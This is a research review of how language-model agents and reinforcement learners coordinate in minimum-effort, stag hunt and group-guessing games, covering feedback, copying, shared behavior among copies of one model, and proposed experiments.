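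*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, a 2026 paper on how agents model their partners, describes how reasoning about a partner can hinder coordination. When two agents that reasoned about each other failed to coordinate in a repeated game, each expected the other to change its choice. This expectation gives each agent a reason to keep its own choice, and if both do, they fail again in the same way.

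### What the information measures add

Riedl also looked for signs of coordination that success rates might miss. One measure, synergy, is information about what two agents will do next that comes only from looking at both together, unlike redundancy, which is information that either agent provides alone. Another measure is how well the current choices of three agents predict the group's next error.

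The GPT-4.1 groups showed synergy under all three prompts, although the evidence was weaker for the third. Three agents' choices helped predict the group's next error only when the prompt told agents to think about others. Agents given that prompt also differed from one another most consistently. Riedl concludes that it turned separate agents into integrated groups with a shared goal.

A predictable group can still fail, for example if its total keeps alternating between too high and too low. Riedl compared the measures with those from shuffled versions of the same games to rule out simple patterns, but the link to success remained weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better. The estimated benefit of the third prompt through increased synergy was about 3 percentage points and not quite statistically significant.

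### Whether the two studies disagree

Riedl writes that the agents' interactions mirror established principles of human groups, while Maini and colleagues emphasize how differently people and models behave. These claims are compatible because Riedl's is about the principle that groups do well when their members share a goal and contribute in complementary ways. Riedl's experiment had no human players, so it could not show that models correct errors or learn from experience as people do.

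The studies also use different measures of how agents differ. Riedl's test detects agents that consistently guess higher or lower than others, or whose guesses drift differently over time. An agent that always guesses a little high would count as distinct even if it changed its number every round. In large student groups, it seemed to help that people differed in how strongly they reacted, and that some did not react at all. A group of models could therefore have distinct members by Riedl's measure and still switch too much by Maini and colleagues' measure.

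The evidence is somewhat mixed on whether prompts can improve performance. Personas helped two of the models Riedl tested, but advice about roles slowed most of the groups in the other study. This could be because personas make the agents different from the start, whereas agents given identical advice have to become different on their own. However, the studies also used different group sizes and prompts.

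### Evidence from newer models

The models in both studies are much less capable than the best models of December 2026. Several recent experiments test newer models on related problems, but none uses Group Binary Search.

The pilot in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) comes closest to this kind of feedback. Eleven agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side won a point while the others lost one. They saw which side had won recently and their own results, but not one another's choices. When all eleven ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, they each lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 if they had flipped coins.

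The agents did badly because they tended to choose the same side. Chong and colleagues then gave each agent in some groups a private random number to help it act differently from the others, but few choices seemed to follow it. The players in this game compete, and the main results come from only one to three runs for each mix of models, but the pilot suggests that copies of a newer model can react to a group signal in the same way even when this hurts them.

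Newer models can do well when they have an obvious way to divide the contributions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked groups of six agents to contribute to a fund with a known target, and showed them everyone's contributions after each round. If the fund fell short, the players might lose their remaining money. Four of the five models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, contributed roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk of losing money.

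The models adjusted little to their partners, though. When the other five players were simple programs that always gave nothing, or always gave so much that the group needed no more, contributing nothing was the most profitable choice, but no model did so. Equal shares work when every player knows the target and the number of players, but in Group Binary Search the target is hidden, so agents have to use the feedback.

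Wang (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other recent models in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, and found a weakness other than constant switching. The test placed 81 agents on a grid, where each had to choose one of three roles that none of its six neighbors had. The agents saw their neighbors' roles but had no memory of earlier rounds. They could also roll a die to choose a role, with odds they set themselves.

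Groups of GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B quickly removed most of the conflicts, then got stuck with 17 to 22 left after 40 rounds. No agent could reduce the conflicts by moving alone, and almost none would temporarily accept an extra conflict so that the group could improve.

Claude Opus 5.5 removed every conflict in both of its runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. In separate tests of a single agent that could not improve its position, it gave itself a 74% chance of staying and a 26% chance of moving and accepting one extra conflict. When it explained a move, it reasoned that a neighbor with the same role faced the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both stayed. Agents 1 away from the target in Group Binary Search also need to mostly stay and occasionally move. But Wang's prompt offered a die, and without it Claude Opus 5.5 never left a position it could not improve.

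More capable models do not necessarily coordinate better. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can switch on a light, but the two have not agreed what the light means. The first player can instead pay to show the other the animal, which is the best choice without a prior agreement.

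The small model Qwen3-14B usually paid to show the animal, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking relied on the light. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the animal more often, but had the opposite effect on some smaller models. The game has no rounds of group feedback, so it cannot show how these models would react to an error in a total. But these results mean we cannot assume the newest models would avoid the failures of 2024 and 2025 just because they are more capable.

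## What happens when language-model agents can see each other's choices

The agents in Group Binary Search never saw one another's numbers, so those games cannot show how agents respond to full feedback. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, came closer to the human experiments by controlling whose past choices each agent could see. When agents could see more of these choices, they did better in some games and much worse in others.

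### From no links to ninety

Ilami and Heydari had groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, play for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. Every agent saw its own history and a short summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added links, each of which let one agent see one other agent's past choices. With all 90 possible links, every agent could see the past choices of all the others.

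The researchers placed between 0 and 90 links at random after the first round and left them unchanged. Twelve groups played each of six games at each of seven information levels. Further runs tested particular patterns and timings of links, bringing the total to 1,080 episodes.

The table gives the rank correlation between the number of links and the group's welfare. Welfare is the sum of all ten agents' payoffs, with each round counting 5% less than the one before.

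| Game | Correlation | Welfare, no links | Welfare, 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: take a safe 10, or try an unknown option that really pays 16 | +0.89 | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing: ten numbers should add up to a hidden target | +0.35 | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt: stag pays 20 if all ten choose it and 0 otherwise, hare always pays 12 | +0.06 | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Threshold public goods: contributions pay off only once they reach 800 tokens | −0.24 | 3,628 | 2,793 |
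| Congestion: a bar pays 10, or −2 if seven or more go, and staying home pays 1 | −0.54 | 192 | 125 |
| Public goods: each token given costs the giver half a token and raises the group's total by four | −0.60 | 9,299 | 5,514 |

All the correlations except the one for the stag hunt are statistically significant. In the first three games, an agent's own interests broadly match the group's. In the last three, agents can gain by contributing less or by crowding into the bar, and more information made the group worse off.

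The welfare figures imply large changes in behavior. In the public goods game, contributions averaged about 13 of 20 tokens with no links and about 6 with all of them. In the congestion game, fully informed groups earned slightly less than they would have if everyone had stayed home in every round.

Sum guessing is a version of Group Binary Search with directional feedback and a wider range of targets. When agents could see everyone's numbers, the average miss fell from about 67 to about 44. But groups were scored on how close they came to the target, so ten agents who all chose the same number could come within 5 of any target and lose few points. The result therefore does not show that full feedback would help a group that has to hit the target exactly.

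The division between helpful and harmful games is based on only six games and one model. If the grouping had nothing to do with the correlations, the three highest correlations would still all fall in the first group one time in twenty. The threshold game also fits the second group only loosely, because agents in it must coordinate as well as avoid free riding. Welfare in that game fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and then dropped to its lowest level at 90.

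### Why the stag hunt says little about full feedback

Of the six games, the stag hunt is closest to the minimum-effort game. It is like a minimum-effort game with two effort levels, where one low choice ruins the result for everyone who chose high. An agent needs to be 60% sure that all nine others will hunt stag, or about 94% sure of each if they choose independently.

Ilami and Heydari's figures show that the model did not quite solve this game, although they treat it as one the model solves at any information level, which would leave no room for links to help. Ten agents who hunted stag in every round would have a welfare of 2,566, but the average was 2,082 with no links and 1,857 with 25 links. When links appeared only late in the game, one set of groups averaged 1,247, less than the 1,540 that ten hare hunters would earn, so some agents must have hunted stag without success.

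Average welfare was higher with full information than with no links. But when groups from the two conditions are compared in pairs, the group without links had higher welfare slightly more often than lower. Probably most groups did well either way, and a few without links failed badly. Twelve groups per level are too few to tell whether links prevented such failures.

A bigger problem is that even agents without links had what counts as full feedback in human experiments. After each round, they received a summary with the number of agents that had chosen hare, which reveals the full distribution of choices in a two-choice game. Links added only which agent had made each choice. The experiment therefore had no condition like the minimum-only feedback in human studies, so it could not have measured the benefit of moving from minimum-only to full feedback.

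### How seeing leads to copying

Ilami and Heydari explain their results by what they call behavioral coupling: agents who see others' choices tend to move toward them. In their simplified model,

next choice = η · (target) + κ · (average choice of visible agents) + (1 − η − κ) · (own last choice).

The target is the choice that the group's feedback points to. The parameter η sets how strongly an agent follows that feedback, and κ sets how strongly it follows the other agents. With more links between agents, a common behavior spreads faster, whether that behavior is good or bad for the group.

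The researchers tested this by comparing each agent's next choice with the last choices of the agents it could see and those it could not. In the stag hunt, an agent was 66 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the agents it could see had chosen stag than if none had. The choices of agents it could not see made almost no difference. Agents also moved toward the choices they could see in four of the other games. In the congestion game, which rewards choosing differently from others, they moved slightly away from those choices.

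A response like this in the stag hunt could come from sound reasoning, since stag is a better choice when others are choosing it. The public goods game gives clearer evidence of copying, because giving a token costs the giver half a token whatever the others do. Agents still gave about 0.4 more tokens for each extra token in the average contribution of the agents they could see.

Agents copied each other more strongly in the stag hunt than in the other five games, and the effect on welfare was least consistent there. This makes sense if copying strengthens whatever the group is already doing.

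Changing the arrangement of links gave similar results. Ilami and Heydari compared four arrangements of 40 links. In one, a narrow bridge joined two tightly linked halves. Groups with this arrangement did worst in all three games in which information hurt, possibly because each half settled into bad habits that the other half could not correct. They had the highest average in the stag hunt, but that difference could be due to chance.

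### How copying can lock in low effort

A minimum-effort game shows why copying has no built-in preference for high effort. Suppose six agents see everyone's choices, ignore the payoffs and move halfway toward the average of the other five. Allowing fractions, their efforts develop like this:

| First round | Second round | Third round | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 7, one at 1 | Five at 6.4, one at 4 | Five at 6.2, one at 5.2 | 6 |
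| Five at 1, one at 7 | Five at 1.6, one at 4 | Five at 1.8, one at 2.8 | 2 |

Both groups end at the average of their first choices. The rule would work the same way whatever the cost of effort. Once all six agree, agents that copy each other have no reason to change their choices, so a group can stay at 2 as easily as at 6.

Agents may follow the majority more closely than they follow the average. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which language-model agents conform along an S-shaped curve, responding little to a few others and sharply once enough others agree. Under a strong version of this rule, the first group would go to 7 and the second to 1.

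Groups of models that answer factual questions show a similar split. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups converged on the right answer when most agents started with it, and settled on a wrong one when most started wrong. Increasing the group size from 6 agents to 24 did not help. When a minority had the right answer, the majority outvoted them in at least 71% of the cases the study counted.

In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, seeing another leader helped human leaders keep their effort high while others lagged, instead of simply copying them. Suppose two members of a group of four choose 40 hours and two choose 0. If all four move toward the average of the others, they settle at 20, but if the two leaders stay at 40 and only the laggards copy, all four reach 40. Full feedback leads to the best outcome here only if some members keep their effort high and the rest copy them.

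Language models can follow a persistent minority under some conditions. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) describes populations of models that had agreed on a name for something. Small groups of agents that kept using a different name could overturn the convention. Experimenters had set those agents in advance to keep using the different name, so the result shows that models can follow leaders, but not whether any would choose to lead if doing so lowered their own payoff.

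### Whether models persist after a failed round

Agents in other stag hunts have failed to coordinate even when they could see everyone's past choices. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this in groups of four. Stag paid 10 if all four chose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always paid 3. Choosing stag was worthwhile if an agent was more than about 67% sure that each of the others would choose it, a much lower threshold than in the ten-player game. Yet groups of four different models had a cooperation rate of 0% when they could not send messages.

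Groups of two pairs from the same model families reached 52%, perhaps because related models agree more easily. Letting each agent send one word before choosing raised the rates to 97% and 100%.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same payoffs and one-word messages to study how agents respond when one of them breaks its word. In each of 20 five-round games, one agent always announced stag and then chose hare. The other agents saw all the earlier choices, and the share of them choosing stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second.

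After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game in all 32 of their appearances, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. Qwen and Llama earned an average of 0.45 points per round, compared with 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek.

This is the nearest counterpart to the human leaders, but persistence made less sense here. A failed stag choice earns 3 points less than hare, and a successful one earns 7 more. With four rounds left, an agent could fail twice more and still come out ahead if the last two rounds succeeded. After that it should give up, and by then a single agent had betrayed the group three times. Yet 38% of the agents' choices in the final round were stag. Human leaders with full feedback also persisted, but the laggards in their groups were free to catch up.

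Whether an agent persists depends on more than its model. GPT-4o always switched permanently in groups of four, but did so in only 10 of its 27 appearances in groups of five or six. The larger groups also contained different models, so group size may not explain the difference.

El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages agents could see. When they told four agents in a ring that each could see only its neighbors' messages, all four chose stag in 5% of rounds. When they applied the same limit without mentioning it, all four chose stag in every round. The agents may have worried about what they could not see, much like the people who watched only their neighbors in Deck and Nikiforakis's real-time experiment. However, the second prompt also left out the number of players, which could explain some of the difference.

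Newer models also respond to visible choices. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, in small groups whose members chose in turn. The experimenters secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them. The next agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the choices it saw were stag than when none were.

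A simple rule, that agents choose stag whenever the visible share of stag choices gives it the higher average payoff, matched 83% of their choices but only about 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Copying others and responding sensibly to what they are likely to do both predict more stag choices after others choose stag, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

### Language models in the weakest-link game itself

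Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on minimum effort. Their ten agents chose an effort from 0 to 10 for five rounds and earned twice the lowest effort minus their own. Each model played 50 of these games in the standard version. Among the 41 models, high effort was common:

| Models | Average effort |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 1B | 9.9–10.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 | 6.1–9.5 |

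About 64% of results were within 20% of the efficient outcome, making this the easiest of the six games in the study. Kumar and colleagues put average human effort in such games at about 3 to 4.

The small models' high effort, which earned them near-perfect scores, may come from a habit of choosing large numbers, with no judgment about what the other players would do. In other games, they also took almost the maximum from a shared resource that they should have preserved, and gave about 9 tokens per round when 1.25 was a fair contribution.

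A group can also have high average effort and still fail to coordinate. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, but the nine lose 10 points each. A group in which everyone chooses 6 has a lower average but earns 6 points per agent. Without the group minimums or the effort in each of the five rounds, the averages do not show whether groups coordinated or improved.

The prompt may also have encouraged high effort, because it described all players choosing 10 as the best outcome for everyone, though with a warning that this required trust. Asking agents to think about what others might do brought them slightly closer to the best outcome across the six games. Group size had no detectable effect overall, even though weakest-link groups ranged from 6 to 20 players. If that held for the weakest-link game alone, it would contrast sharply with human groups, but the estimate pools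 all six games.

On feedback, Kumar and colleagues report only that each prompt summarized the previous rounds. They do not specify whether the summary listed every agent's effort or just the minimum, or whether agents could discuss their plans before choosing. They also did not compare different kinds of feedback.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared minimum-only with full feedback among language models in a minimum-effort game. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varies what identical agents see of earlier play, but in a route-choice game. A study making the comparison would need a design in which agents can succeed or fail to coordinate and groups differ only in the feedback they receive.

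Groups of six agents could play the version of the game that Deck and Nikiforakis used, with efforts from 1 to 7. All agents would see their own past choices and payoffs. One set of groups would also see the group's minimum effort, another the anonymous distribution of efforts, and a third each member's choice under a fixed label. The third set would show whether it helps to know that the same member keeps choosing less effort than the others. Agents should not be able to send messages, and the prompt should explain the payoffs without recommending a choice.

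An experiment would first need payoffs at which agents sometimes fail to coordinate, because feedback can't improve the result if every agent opens with 7. If the cost of effort doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, an agent would need to be 80% confident, rather than 40%, that all five others will choose high effort to justify doing the same. If agents still opened with 7, programs could fill some of the seats for a few rounds, playing effort 1, before agents took over. The cost could later return to 0.10 to test whether the group recovers, as Brandts and Cooper tested by raising the bonus.

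Experiments should also vary the starting mix of choices. If agents copy one another, full feedback should help groups in which one agent starts with less effort than the rest and hurt groups in which one agent starts with more, compared with minimum-only feedback. An average over both kinds of group could show no effect even if feedback had a large effect in each.

Experimenters could run a cheaper test by showing made-up histories to single agents. In each history, the agent has just chosen 7 and the minimum was 1. The experimenter would vary how many of the other five chose 7 rather than 1, while keeping the minimum and the agent's payoff the same. If only two of the five had chosen 7, an agent that copies the majority would drop to 1, whereas an agent that persists in trying to lead the group upward would choose 7 again. Giving the same histories to an agent that chose 1 would show whether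 it moves up when others have already chosen 7.

The main measure should be the group minimum over time, with wasted effort, the switching rate and the share of groups that reach 7 as secondary measures. About 170 groups per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 65%. With three kinds of feedback and ten rounds, the experiment would need about 31,000 choices for each model and starting mix, roughly a seventh of the number Ilami and Heydari collected.

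## Uncertainty about others when the agents are copies of one model

People choose low effort in minimum-effort games largely because they cannot be sure that the others will choose high effort. Six copies of one language model may not have this problem, because whatever leads one to choose 7 will probably lead the others to choose it too. How much this helps depends on how similar their choices are and whether the agents take this similarity into account.

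### Copies that treat each other as strangers

Suppose six copies play with the payoffs in the first table of this report. Choosing 7 is worthwhile for an agent that is more than 40% sure all five others will choose 7. If it thinks they choose independently, it needs to be about 83% sure of each one. An agent that is 80% sure of each one puts the chance that all five choose 7 at only 33%, so it chooses 1. The other copies make the same estimate, so they choose 1 too. If the agents were 85% sure of each one, the chance for all five would be 44% and all six would choose 7.

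Perfectly identical copies all choose the same effort, but it can be the worst choice as easily as the best. In a human group, one pessimist can lower the minimum for five optimists. Among identical copies, the minimum is whatever each agent chooses, so a larger group does worse only if its size makes every agent more pessimistic.

### Copies that reason from their likeness

An agent that knows the others will choose the same number it does can skip this calculation. The only possible outcomes are the seven in which everyone chooses the same number, and 7 gives the highest payoff. This is true for any group size, as long as each agent's payoff rises when everyone increases their effort by one step.

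This kind of reasoning is called superrationality. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player who knows that another reasons in the same way can predict the other's move by examining their own reasoning. The idea is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so an agent could expect its copy to match its choice and still see a reason to defect. The minimum-effort game does not have this conflict, because an agent that expects its copies to choose 7 earns the most by choosing 7 too. Even an agent that rejects superrationality has reason to choose 7 if it is at least 40% sure that its copies will all do so.

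Real copies may be only partly alike. Let r be the chance that the other five all choose as the agent does. Otherwise, suppose they choose independently, each choosing 7 with probability q. An agent that chooses 7 can then expect all the others to do so with probability

p = r + (1 − r) · q⁵.

If q is 50%, p exceeds 40% once r is above about 38%. With fourteen others, r must be above 40%. Group size hardly matters here because the agent relies on one shared tendency instead of many separate decisions.

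### How randomness and outsiders bring the doubt back

Copies do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose every copy has the same chance of choosing 7, but each makes its own random draw:

| Chance that each copy chooses 7 | All five others do | All fourteen others do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 77% | 49% |
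| 90% | 59% | 23% |
| 80% | 33% | 4% |

If each copy chooses 7 only 90% of the time, choosing 7 is still worthwhile for an agent in a group of six, but not in a group of fifteen. Rare slips also add up over a game. If each of six copies chooses 7 in 99% of rounds, the chance that all six choose 7 in ten straight rounds is only 55%.

A slip to 1 costs each of the other five agents $1.50 and also makes the copies less alike. Each agent's prompt contains its own past choices, so the agent that slipped is now responding to a different prompt from the others, though all six still run on the same model.

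In Crawford's model, partial likeness between players reduces the downward drift but does not stop it. If the players' random deviations have a correlation of ρ, the drift is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 still leaves about a third of it.

If five copies always act alike and the sixth agent runs on another model, the original problem returns in a milder form. Each copy needs 40% confidence that the sixth agent will choose high effort. With two agents from each of three models, an agent needs about 63% confidence in each of the other two models. The difficulty of coordinating depends on the number of separate decision-makers, which can be much smaller than the number of agents.

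This may explain why, in the four-player stag hunts described earlier, groups of two pairs of related models cooperated more without messages than groups of four different models. If related models act alike, each agent in the paired groups needed only 30% confidence that the other pair would cooperate, while each agent in a group of four different models needed 67% confidence in each of the other three.

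### How often copies agree

The best comparison with people comes from Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 301 Americans and 16 language models 12 open-ended questions, such as to name a city or a color. Some participants could give any valid answer, others had to match another player, and the rest had to give a different answer from the other player. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

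| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Most of the copies' agreement came from giving their usual answers, since they agreed 58% of the time even with no reason to match. But they also adapted to the task. When the models were asked to name a positive number, the share of answers that were 1 rose from 5.8% when any number would do to 78.8% when they had to match.

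Copies of a model that usually agree in pairs can still often disagree in larger groups. Suppose a model gives one answer 85% of the time and its other answers are all different. Two copies will agree 72% of the time, but six copies will all agree only 38% of the time. Copies should agree more often in a minimum-effort game, where one choice is better for everyone. According to *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models in such games consistently chose numbers that led to efficient outcomes, and scored much higher than people.

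### What makes an answer stand out

When several answers are equally good, players can match without discussion by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The scores below are for questions on which players had to match. Random choices would score 1, and full agreement would give a score equal to the number of options.

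| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family matched one another's answers more easily than models from different families.

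The models often matched each other on different answers than people did. When asked to choose among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71, slightly less than when they had no reason to match.

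Models also tended to choose the first option in the list, sometimes because they expected another model to do the same. Choosing the first option produces a match only if both agents see the options in the same order. More reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-oss-120B often picked the first option after a long chain of reasoning.

Hayler and colleagues found that choices also depend on wording. In the cat-and-dog game described earlier, they replaced the signals "light on" and "light off" with red and blue lights, leaving the payoffs unchanged. GPT models then more often paid to show the animal, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B did so less often. Two copies of one model might therefore choose differently if their instructions were worded differently.

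### Whether agents make use of being copies

Telling agents that they face a copy of themselves is an easy way to encourage them to reason from their similarity, but it has had little consistent benefit. When Ballestero and colleagues told models this, agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points on questions where the models had to give the same answer. The models wrote more about the other player's identity in their reasoning, but their answers hardly changed.

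In the cat-and-dog game, the same information made things worse. Showing the animal guarantees the pair 5 points. Using the light instead earns 10 points if the partner guesses correctly and loses 10 if not, so it is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to guess correctly. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance, it showed the animal in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It behaved as if its copy would understand the light, but it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so the signal was useless.

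Coordination should be easier in minimum-effort games than in games where agents must invent a convention, because the payoff table shows the best common choice. But the effect of telling agents that they are playing with copies of themselves may depend on the rest of the prompt. In the public goods experiments of *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions in five or six of nine prompt pairings. In the first experiment, it lowered most models' contributions if the prompt encouraged them to serve the group and raised them if it encouraged selfishness.

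Sinishaw and colleagues told all 13 of their models that the other players ran on the same model. Each game lasted one round and was scored on a scale where 0 was the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 was the best joint outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the two-player stag hunt but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect this if being told that the other player is a copy affects a model's choice more when matching that player is also in its own interest. However, no model played without being told this about the other players, and an agent that aimed for the largest payoff would also do well in a stag hunt.

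Larger groups were much harder for the 11 smaller models that played in them. In games with four to six agents where the two teams had to make similar choices, eight of those models scored below zero with two possible actions, and all 11 did with three. These games are more complicated than choosing a common effort level. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not play them because of the cost.

### Groups of different models

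Different models still have more in common than strangers do, and in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues they matched more often than people did. In a smaller informal test, reasoning models from five companies tried to give the same answers to 75 short prompts, and pairs of models agreed on 43% of them on average. They did well on concrete prompts, such as naming a European capital, where all of them chose Paris, and worse on open-ended ones.

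Less agreement can also mean less cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 16 models and found that most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

Models that each choose consistently can still fail to coordinate with each other. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play a game in which two players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more, and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. A minimum-effort group could fail in the same way if one model always aimed for the best common outcome and another always chose the secure option.

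### Why likeness hurts when agents must differ

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of Qwen3.5 ten steps to collect eight targets without communicating. Using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the agents succeeded in 96.7% of games when both had to choose the same target at the same time. They succeeded in only 40.7% when exactly one agent had to choose each target, because they kept choosing the same ones.

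Choosing at random cannot guarantee that two agents differ. If they choose among K options with the same probabilities, the chance that they differ is at most 1 − 1/K, or 7/8 with eight targets. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must differ four times in a row, with fewer targets left each time, and the chance of that is at most 27%. The chance that they match can reach 100%.

When Ballestero and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes answers more random, copies became better at giving different answers but worse at giving the same one. Even at the highest temperature, people were better than the copies at giving different answers.

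Yuan and colleagues had more success with a prompt that asked agents to work out a division of labor from the task and their roles, such as leader and follower. The success rate rose to 99.3% when agents had to split the targets and to 100% when they had to share them. The agents' similarity became useful because both arrived at the same plan and used their roles to decide which part to carry out.

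A similar rule might help in Group Binary Search, such as having only the first player on a list correct the last small error. Mixing models did not solve the problem there, because the agents still had no agreed division of labor.

### Whether a good first choice is only recall

Language models have probably read about minimum-effort games during training, so an agent that opens with 7 may be recalling the efficient equilibrium. If all the copies recall the same answer, this can still coordinate them, much as a shared custom coordinates people. But the same literature describes large groups falling to an effort of 1, so recall does not necessarily lead to high effort.

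Sinishaw and colleagues made it unlikely that models were remembering a particular payoff table by using payoffs that were not round numbers, rotating the action labels and varying the number of actions from two to ten. Gemini 3.5 Flash still averaged between 0.77 and 1.00 for every number of actions, though it could have recognized the general type of game. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues offers less protection against recall because it closely followed the published 1990 game and its prompt described the best outcome.

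Recall matters more when testing whether feedback helps, because feedback cannot improve the result of a group whose agents all open with 7 from memory. One-round games cannot show how agents respond to feedback either.

Experimenters could check for a habit of choosing high numbers by making each step of effort cost more than it brings in, for example by raising the cost from $0.10 to $0.25 and reducing the benefit to $0.10. Everyone would then do best by choosing 1, so an agent that still opened with 7 would not be responding to the payoffs. To test whether later choices depend on feedback, experimenters could show some groups the minimum from another group's game instead of their own. If these groups made the same choices as groups shown their own minimum, even when the minimums differed, the agents would not be learning from the feedback, however well they performed.

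## Agents that learn from reward alone

Many AI agents are never given a payoff table. They try an action, receive a payoff and adjust their policy (the rule they use to choose actions) over thousands of trials. Some receive their own payoff, and others receive a reward shared by the whole team. A person who knows the payoff table and earns 15 cents from effort 7 can work out that the group minimum was 1, but an agent without the table learns only that effort 7 gave a low payoff.

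### How trial and error leads to low effort

The simplest method is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019), in *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1993 paper by Tan, which gave each agent its own copy of an algorithm called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action pays. In a game without changing circumstances, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

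new estimate = old estimate + α · (payoff − old estimate),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by choosing at random, since it would otherwise learn nothing about the alternatives.

Suppose six such agents choose between efforts 1 and 7 with the payoffs in the first table of this report. Effort 1 always pays $0.75. Effort 7 pays $1.65 if all five others also choose 7, and $0.15 if they don't. If each of the others independently chooses 7 with probability q, effort 7 pays on average

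0.15 + 1.50 · q⁵.

| Chance that each other agent chooses 7 | Average payoff from 7 | Payoff from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.15 | $0.75 |
| 50% | $0.20 | $0.75 |
| 80% | $0.64 | $0.75 |
| 90% | $1.04 | $0.75 |

At the start the agents choose at random, so effort 7 earns about 20 cents and every agent comes to prefer 1. From then on they choose 7 only when they explore. If they explore in 10% of trials and choose 7 in half of those, each agent chooses it 5% of the time. When one agent tries 7, the other five will all choose it too about once in three million attempts.

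Exploration can also ruin a good outcome. If all six agents already prefer 7 but explore in 40% of trials, each chooses 7 only 80% of the time. Choosing 7 then earns an average of $0.64, and the agents learn to prefer 1 again. They would keep choosing 7 only if they explored in fewer than about a third of trials.

This problem is known as relative overgeneralization (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The agents' average rewards are accurate, but they come from rounds when their partners were still experimenting, and the agents give up on effort level 7 before those partners have settled.

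Exploration acts much like players' personal deviations in Crawford's model of sinking minimums, and both hurt larger groups more. Effort 7 averages $0.90 against one random partner, so two learners would come to prefer it, but it averages only about $0.53 against two random partners. In the 1990 experiment, human pairs with fixed partners also did well, while large groups failed.

But people started with higher effort than the learners. They knew the payoffs, and far more of them chose 7 than 1 in the first round. Their effort fell as they reacted to each round's minimum, whereas the learners' effort falls because they respond to their average reward over many trials. A programmer can also change how much the learners explore and when they stop.

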